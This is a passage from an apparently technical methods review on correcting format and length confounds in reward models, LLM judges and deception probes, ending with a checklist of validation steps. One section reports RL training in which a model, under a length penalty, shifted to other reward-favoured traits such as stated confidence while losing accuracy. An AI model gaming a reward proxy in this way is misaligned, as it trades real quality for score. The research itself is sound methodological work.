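| Effect of comments on correct code | +0.083 | −0.041 | −0.124 |
| Effect of comments on buggy code | +0.154 | +0.035 | −0.119 |
| Correct minus buggy, both terse | +0.158 | +0.160 | +0.002 |
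| Correct minus buggy, both commented | +0.087 | +0.084 | −0.003 |
| Prefers terse correct to commented buggy | 0.507 | 0.586 | +0.079 |
| Prefers commented correct to terse buggy | 0.615 | 0.550 | −0.065 |

Before the correction, the reward model ranked a terse correct program above a commented buggy one only about half the time. The correction clearly reduced the effect of comments, but the experiment doesn't show that it eliminated the effect. The 95% confidence interval for the remaining effect on correct code runs from −0.110 to +0.031, so the effect could now be as large as before but in the opposite direction. To claim removal, a researcher would have to decide in advance what range of effects is negligible, then show that the whole interval lies within it.

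The stable difference between correct and buggy code is weaker evidence for the correction than it seems. In 341 of the 353 problems, the correct and buggy programs had identical format features, so any correction based on those features would have subtracted almost the same amount from both and left the difference nearly unchanged. The result doesn't show what would happen if correct programs had more comments than buggy ones.

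The correction also improved accuracy when the buggy program had the comments and reduced it when the correct program did. This made the errors more even across the two cases but not much rarer. If both cases are equally common, the reward model picks the correct program 56.1% of the time before the correction and 56.8% after it. Whether the corrected score is more useful therefore depends on whether correct or buggy programs have more comments in practice.

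Two further tests confirmed that the correction can reduce the effect of comments. A larger reward model from the same family penalised comments instead of rewarding them. The penalty on correct code was 0.335, and the correction reduced it to 0.055. On HumanEval, another set of programming problems, the original reward model scored the commented buggy program above the terse correct one 98.6% of the time. The correction reduced the effect of comments there from 1.24 to 0.08, but the model then scored the terse correct program higher only 46.6% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. The correction only removes the effect of comments, and the model's scores had barely depended on correctness before it was applied.

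The larger model's results also show that a common screening statistic, the share of variance explained by format features, can mislead. Format features explained only 2.3% of the variance in its scores, but comments still had a large effect within each problem. The share was small because most of the variance in scores came from differences between problems.

A test like this can introduce its own confounds. In an early version, the tool that inserted the errors also standardised the layout of the buggy programs, so the format features alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.638. Weon and Kang fixed this by passing all the programs through the same tool.

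### Length-only corrections and new styles of comment

Many corrections adjust only for length, so Weon and Kang also tested one of these. Adding a single comment line to correct code lowered its reward by 0.227, whereas the longer edit with a docstring raised it by 0.083. A linear correction for length reduced the first bias slightly, to −0.170, but made the second more than seven times as large, at +0.620.

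Both effects moved upwards, so the fitted slope must have been negative: longer programs scored lower on average. The edits alone would have produced a positive slope, since the longest versions scored highest. The negative slope therefore probably reflects differences between problems, such as lower rewards for long solutions to hard problems. Subtracting it gave every program a bonus for added text, including text that already raised the score.

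Weon and Kang tried three nonlinear length corrections in place of the linear one, but all four effects (a comment line or a docstring, on correct or buggy code) remained statistically different from zero under each. A correction based only on length can't distinguish a plain comment from a docstring with the same number of characters.

The correction with nine features reduced all four effects to values statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, it didn't transfer reliably to other styles of comment. These are the effects on correct code when they applied the correction, fitted on the original style, to three new ones:

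| Style of added text | Effect before | Effect after |
|---|---|---|
| Original: docstring, inline comments and a closing comment | +0.083 | −0.041 |
| Comment above the function, docstring listing the arguments, comment before the return | −0.159 | +0.195 |
| Comment at the end of every statement | −1.150 | −0.185 |
| Docstring at the top of the file and blank lines | −0.340 | −0.695 |

The first two styles are nearly identical in the features the correction uses. They average 466 and 474 characters, and each has two comment lines and a docstring. But the reward model favoured one and penalised the other, so no formula based on these features could correct both. Fitting the correction on both styles together made the results for the other two styles worse than before, at −0.578 and −1.024. A successful test on one kind of edit is therefore evidence only about that kind, and researchers who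 want to make a broader claim should leave other kinds out of the fitting and test the correction on them.

### Gains on a chosen subset

When paired edits aren't available, researchers can compare a score with labels before and after correction. Weon and Kang did this with 8,000 candidate answer sentences for 1,604 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension data set. The readout was the relevance score from a cross-encoder, a small model that processes a question and a sentence together. Each label recorded whether the sentence contained the answer that a human annotator had marked.

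Weon and Kang first trained a surface predictor, a classifier given only the lengths of the question and the sentence and the number of words they shared. It predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.813. They used the sentences it misclassified, about 18% of the total, as the subset for measuring improvement. The correction then removed the part of the relevance score that these features and the sentence's vocabulary predicted. They had fixed the whole procedure before the cross-encoder scored anything.

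| Sentences | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Those the surface predictor got wrong | 0.706 | 0.882 |
| Those the surface predictor flagged as answers | 0.912 | 0.812 |
| All | 0.932 | 0.836 |

The gain on the first group replicates. It was 0.155 with labels from different annotators, compared with 0.176 with the original labels. The same procedure produced gains of 0.056 on questions about film plots and 0.256 on Natural Questions, a set of search queries, but agreement over all sentences fell by 0.084 and 0.066 respectively.

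The corrected score also ranked sentences less accurately. For SQuAD questions with at least one sentence in the subset, the mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.876 to 0.824. (This measure is the average, over questions, of 1 divided by the rank of the highest-ranked correct sentence.) A user couldn't apply the correction only where it helps, because finding the subset requires the labels. Weon and Kang searched for rules that used only observable features and found none that improved agreement over all sentences.

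It's harder to say whether the score became more valid. Overall agreement could have fallen even if the correction removed no signal, because sharing words with the question may be only a cue that happens to work in these data. Removing length can hurt a noisy deception probe in the same way, when long responses really are more often deceptive. But a sentence that repeats the question's words may be more relevant, in which case the correction did remove signal.

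When Weon and Kang edited sentences to replace shared words with synonyms, leaving the answer intact, the original relevance score fell by 5.02 on average and the corrected score by only 0.66. This suggests that the correction removed much of the response to shared words. However, an LLM judge rated the sentences' fluency at 4.8 out of 5 before the edit and 2.7 after it, so the original score may have fallen partly because the edited sentences read badly.

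### Why the subset favours a gain

The subset consists of cases where the surface predictor is wrong. On SQuAD, these tend to be answers that share few words with the question and non-answers that share many. Lowering the scores of sentences with many shared words is therefore likely to improve results on this subset, even if the original scores had no bias towards those sentences.

We can see this with a deception probe that doesn't respond to length at all. Its readout is T, and length has a correlation of 0.8 with deception. Regressing the readout on length gives a slope of 0.8, so the "corrected" readout is T − 0.8C. The surface predictor guesses that long responses are deceptive and short ones honest:

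| Response | T | C | Surface predictor | Readout before | Readout after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, short | 0.5 | −0.5 | Wrong | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Honest, long | −0.5 | 0.5 | Wrong | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Deceptive, long | 0.5 | 1 | Right | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Honest, short | −0.5 | −1 | Right | −0.5 | 0.3 |

In the first two rows, the gap between deceptive and honest grows from 1.0 to 1.8 because T and C have opposite signs, so subtracting 0.8C moves the readout further in the right direction. In the last two rows, the correction reverses the order. With normally distributed variables, the surface predictor is wrong for only about 20% of responses, so the correction hurts many more responses than it helps.

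Weon and Kang simulated this case with a little noise, using a score that had no confound. The correction raised the AUROC on the subset from 0.903 to 0.987 but lowered it overall from 0.973 to 0.748. Because the subset test can show an improvement even when there is no confound to correct, they use it only to reject corrections that fail it, and they require anyone who reports a gain on the subset to report the overall change beside it.

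The result may differ on a subset chosen another way. The HANS benchmark tests whether models rely on three kinds of shortcut when deciding if one sentence follows from another. The same correction raised the AUROC by 0.104 on the items for one shortcut and lowered it by 0.064 and 0.200 on the items for the other two. An average over the benchmark would have suggested that the correction had no effect.

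### When the diagnostics improve and the score gets worse

Weon and Kang used their programs to show what happens as a confound and a target come to coincide. They asked three judges, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, to rate each program's correctness from 0 to 100. For each problem, they then kept one correct and one buggy program. By choosing more often the pair in which the correct program had the comments, they could raise the correlation between comments and correctness from 0 to 1 without changing any program or rating. These are the results for Haiku 4.5:

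| Correlation of comments with correctness | Variance in ratings that format explains | Gain on subset | AUROC overall | Ranks the correct program higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0% | +0.031 | 0.810 → 0.814 | 83% → 85% |
| 0.4 | 1% | +0.080 | 0.814 → 0.756 | 83% → 73% |
| 0.8 | 19% | +0.128 | 0.811 → 0.615 | 82% → 57% |
| 1.0 | 31% | – | 0.810 → 0.546 | 82% → 50% |

Format hardly affected the judge's ratings. It explained none of their variance in the balanced sample, and the judge's uncorrected performance was the same in every row, so the correction caused all of the loss in performance. A researcher who looked only at the second and third columns would think that format bias was growing and that the correction was increasingly successful. In the last row, where the surface predictor makes no errors and the subset is empty, the corrected ratings are no better than chance at picking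 the correct program.

Weon and Kang had set thresholds for deciding whether to correct a score, and their procedure would not have corrected the judges in any of these samples. At high correlations, however, this was because the judges still did well on the subset, not because the procedure detected the overlap between comments and correctness. In a simulation where the score did respond to the confound, every threshold allowed the correction at a correlation of 0.8, and the overall AUROC fell from 0.933 to 0.737. The correction did harm at correlations above about 0.49.

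These results also raise doubts about correcting newer judges by default. Format explained none of the variance in any of the three Claude judges' ratings in the balanced sample. On WikiQA, a question-answering data set, surface features explained 3% of the variance in Haiku 4.5's scores, compared with 31% for the older cross-encoder. Four tests are too few to show that newer judges are generally free of such biases, especially since a low overall figure can hide a strong effect within problems. But if a judge has little bias, correcting its scores can't help much and can still remove signal.

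### What linear removal leaves behind

Even when a corrected score has no linear relationship with the confound, a more flexible predictor may still recover the confound from the score. On SNLI, where a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, Weon and Kang tried to predict the surface predictor's verdict from the score alone. With a linear predictor, the AUROC fell from 0.627 before the correction to 0.451 after it. With a nonlinear predictor, it rose from 0.581 to 0.827, so the correction made the confound much easier to recover nonlinearly.

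Subtracting a regression's prediction from a classifier's score leaves information about the prediction in the corrected score. Suppose the classifier's scores are all close to 0 or 1, and the regression predicts 0.3 for items with one kind of wording and 0.6 for items with another. After subtraction, items of the first kind score about −0.3 or 0.7, and items of the second kind score about −0.6 or 0.4. The two kinds can have the same average, in which case a linear check finds no difference because it only compares averages. But each of the four values occurs with only one kind of wording, so the corrected score still shows which wording an item had.

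A nonlinear pattern left in the corrected scores matters less if people only compare average scores than if another model learns from them, since that model may pick up the pattern. Weon and Kang also tested a nonlinear method that removes the pattern, but the resulting scores are no longer on the original scale.

### Planting a null and planting an effect

The true effect is rarely known in real data, so researchers can test a correction on data they create with a known answer. A planted null is a simulated data set that contains the confound but no real effect. If a correction method still finds an effect there, it isn't controlling for the confound. A planted effect adds a signal of known size to test whether the method preserves it.

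Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length*, used both tests in a study of context compression, which shortens a document before a language model reads it. They measured whether a compressor keeps the sentences that human readers highlight, using 120 web documents, each highlighted by at least 12 readers. Readers highlight more sentences near the beginning, and highlighted sentences tend to be longer, so a compressor that only favours early or long sentences appears to agree with readers.

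Their main method compared each highlighted sentence with others from the same document that were not highlighted but had nearly the same position and relative length. To test this method and three simpler ones, they kept the real documents and highlights but simulated 200 compressors that chose sentences only by position and length. Any further preference for highlighted sentences was then a false positive. The nominal rate of false positives was 2.5%, and the actual rates were:

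| Method | Strong confound | Confound as strong as in a language model's choices | No confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare within ten bands of position | 36.5% | 20.5% | 5.0% |
| Compare within three bands of length | 100% | 16.0% | 4.0% |
| Compare within bands of both | 13.0% | 4.5% | 6.0% |
| Match on both | 4.5% | 7.0% | 5.5% |

Controlling for position alone produced false positives in a fifth to over a third of the simulations with a confound. Matching on both position and length produced far fewer, but the rate was still about twice the nominal one, even with no confound, so the confidence intervals are probably a little too narrow for reasons unrelated to either property. The first two columns also show that the result depends on the strength of the simulated confound, so it's worth trying several.

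The matching method gave plausible results on real compressors. Keeping only the opening of each document had an apparent advantage of 0.097 for highlighted sentences, which fell to 0.003 after matching, as it should, because that rule uses only position. For sentences that GPT-5.4 ranked as important, the advantage fell only from 0.224 to 0.196.

The planted effects are a weaker test. Nakayashiki and Watanabe planted advantages of 0.25 and 0.50 under the strong confound, and all four methods detected them every time. But comparing within bands of length also found an effect in every simulation that had none, so detecting a planted effect is little evidence that a method works. Checking whether each method estimates the right size would be more informative. Nakayashiki and Watanabe also planted only effects larger than the one they measured for GPT-5.4, so these simulations don't show how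 well the methods detect smaller ones.

The test result also depends on how the planted effect correlates with the confound. In the deception probe example, with β = 0.8 and a correlation of 0.6 between length and deception, residualization removes part of the signal. If a researcher adds 1 point to the scores of randomly chosen responses, the effect is unrelated to length and residualization leaves it intact. The test would then wrongly suggest that the method preserves signal. If the planted property instead has a correlation of 0.6 with length, as deception does, only 64% of its effect remains. Since the real correlation is usually unknown, the researcher should plant effects with a range of correlations and report how much of each remains.

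Such simulations can only test for confounds that the researcher includes. For example, readers and language models might both favour sentences that repeat a document's main topic words. Nakayashiki and Watanabe estimated that this shared preference could account for up to 0.073 of GPT-5.4's advantage of 0.196. When they also matched sentences on a related property, the centrality of their vocabulary to the document, the advantage fell by only about 0.01.

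### Optimizing against a corrected score

A correction can work on existing responses but fail once a model trains on the corrected score, because training produces new responses. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) study one such failure, where a correction removes the reward for one superficial property and training then increases another property that the reward model also favours.

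They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a public reward model, using a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO. In some runs they subtracted a penalty of 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens to discourage long responses. They ran each version four times, with these average results:

| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Confidence the model states in its answers | 0.80 | 0.84 |
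| AUROC of that confidence for distinguishing right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU didn't change, and the model's sycophancy didn't change significantly. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the decline.

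This is good evidence that a length penalty can shorten responses while making a model less accurate. It is weaker evidence for substitution, because stated confidence rose by only 0.04 and the fall in accuracy may have resulted directly from the pressure to be brief. Lamparth and colleagues also chose the size of the penalty instead of estimating how much the reward model favours length, so the larger penalty may have been too strong.

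More generally, they prove that no score calculated on a fixed test set can show whether a correction will succeed in training, even if researchers know the true quality of every response in the set, because the outcome also depends on the model being trained.

A linear example shows why. Suppose a reward model scores responses as T + 0.8C + 0.5D, where T is quality, C is length and D is how confident a response sounds. The correction removes 0.8C exactly. Training raises the reward while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. If the three properties are normally distributed among the starting model's responses, training changes the average of each property by its covariance with the reward, divided by the strength of that penalty. Set the strength and all variances to 1, and let quality and confidence be uncorrelated. The other correlations are either zero or 0.5 in size:

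| Longer responses from the starting model are | Change in quality, original → corrected reward | Change in confidence, original → corrected reward | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse, equally confident | +0.6 → +1.0 | +0.5 → +0.5 | Success |
| Worse, less confident | +0.6 → +1.0 | +0.1 → +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| Better, less confident | +1.4 → +1.0 | +0.1 → +0.5 | Substitution |
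| Better, equally confident | +1.4 → +1.0 | +0.5 → +0.5 | Over-correction |

Every row uses the same reward model and correction, and average length always ends up 0.8 lower than with the original reward. Measuring length would therefore suggest success in every row. In the third row, however, rewarding length had indirectly made responses less confident, so the correction made them more confident.

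Some of the quality in that row is lost because the corrected reward is a weaker incentive overall. If the researcher scales it up until training moves the model as far from its starting point as it did before the correction, the gain in quality recovers from 1.0 to 1.35, but confidence rises by 0.68 instead of 0.5. This is why Lamparth and colleagues ask researchers to report the scale of the reward before and after correction.

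They also prove that researchers can distinguish the four outcomes by measuring true quality and all the other suspected confounds in the responses of models optimized against both rewards. They recommend using at least two different starting models and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Instead of a full training run, researchers can use best-of-N selection, which generates several responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. The result covers only the properties they measured.

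Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported all of this evidence. The corrections may still have worked. Twelve of the works reported better results after optimization, but without checking enough other properties to rule out side effects.

A correction can fail even when an overall statistic suggests that it worked. Lamparth and colleagues retested Huang and colleagues' calibration for length on five reward models. When they pooled responses to different prompts, the calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, four of the five models now favoured shorter ones, and in three of those four the new bias was larger than the original. Best-of-N selection compares responses to the same prompt, so the pooled correlation was the wrong one to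 check. With one of the corrected models, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, fell by 3.6 points.

### Checks in order

The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most demanding. Each supports only the claim beside it, and passing a later check doesn't make up for failing an earlier one.

1. Before computing any corrected scores, write down the target, the suspected confounds, the population and the smallest effect that matters. This supports no claim about the score, but readers can then trust that the researcher didn't choose the test to fit the result.
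2. Run the method on planted nulls with confounds of several strengths. If false positives stay near the nominal rate, the method doesn't mistake those confounds for an effect.
3. Plant effects of realistic sizes, including some that are correlated with the confound. If the estimates are close to the planted values, the method preserves signals of that size and correlation.
4. Compare paired edits before and after the correction. A smaller difference shows that this kind of edit affects the score less. The word "removed" requires a confidence interval that lies entirely within the limits from step 1.
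5. Repeat step 4 with styles of edit that played no part in fitting the correction. Success extends the claim to those styles.
6. Try to recover the confound from the corrected score with a nonlinear predictor. If it does no better than chance, the researcher can claim that this predictor finds no trace of the confound, which is more than a correlation of zero shows.
7. Compare the score with ground truth for the target, both on the whole population and on any subset of interest. A gain on a subset supports a claim about that subset only, and if the surface predictor's errors define the subset, it isn't evidence of a confound. A gain on the whole population supports the claim that the score agrees better with the target in data like these. A small labelled sample can also serve as a gate for deciding whether to use the correction.
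8. Repeat step 7 on data where the confound and the target vary independently, with labels that the confound doesn't affect. If agreement improves here and step 4 also succeeded, the researcher can claim that the score has become a more valid measure of the target with respect to that confound.
9. Test the score in its intended use. Better rankings or fewer missed cases at a fixed rate of false alarms support a claim of usefulness for that task. If a model will train on the score, the test has to include optimized responses from more than one starting model, and the claim extends only to the properties that the researcher measured in them.
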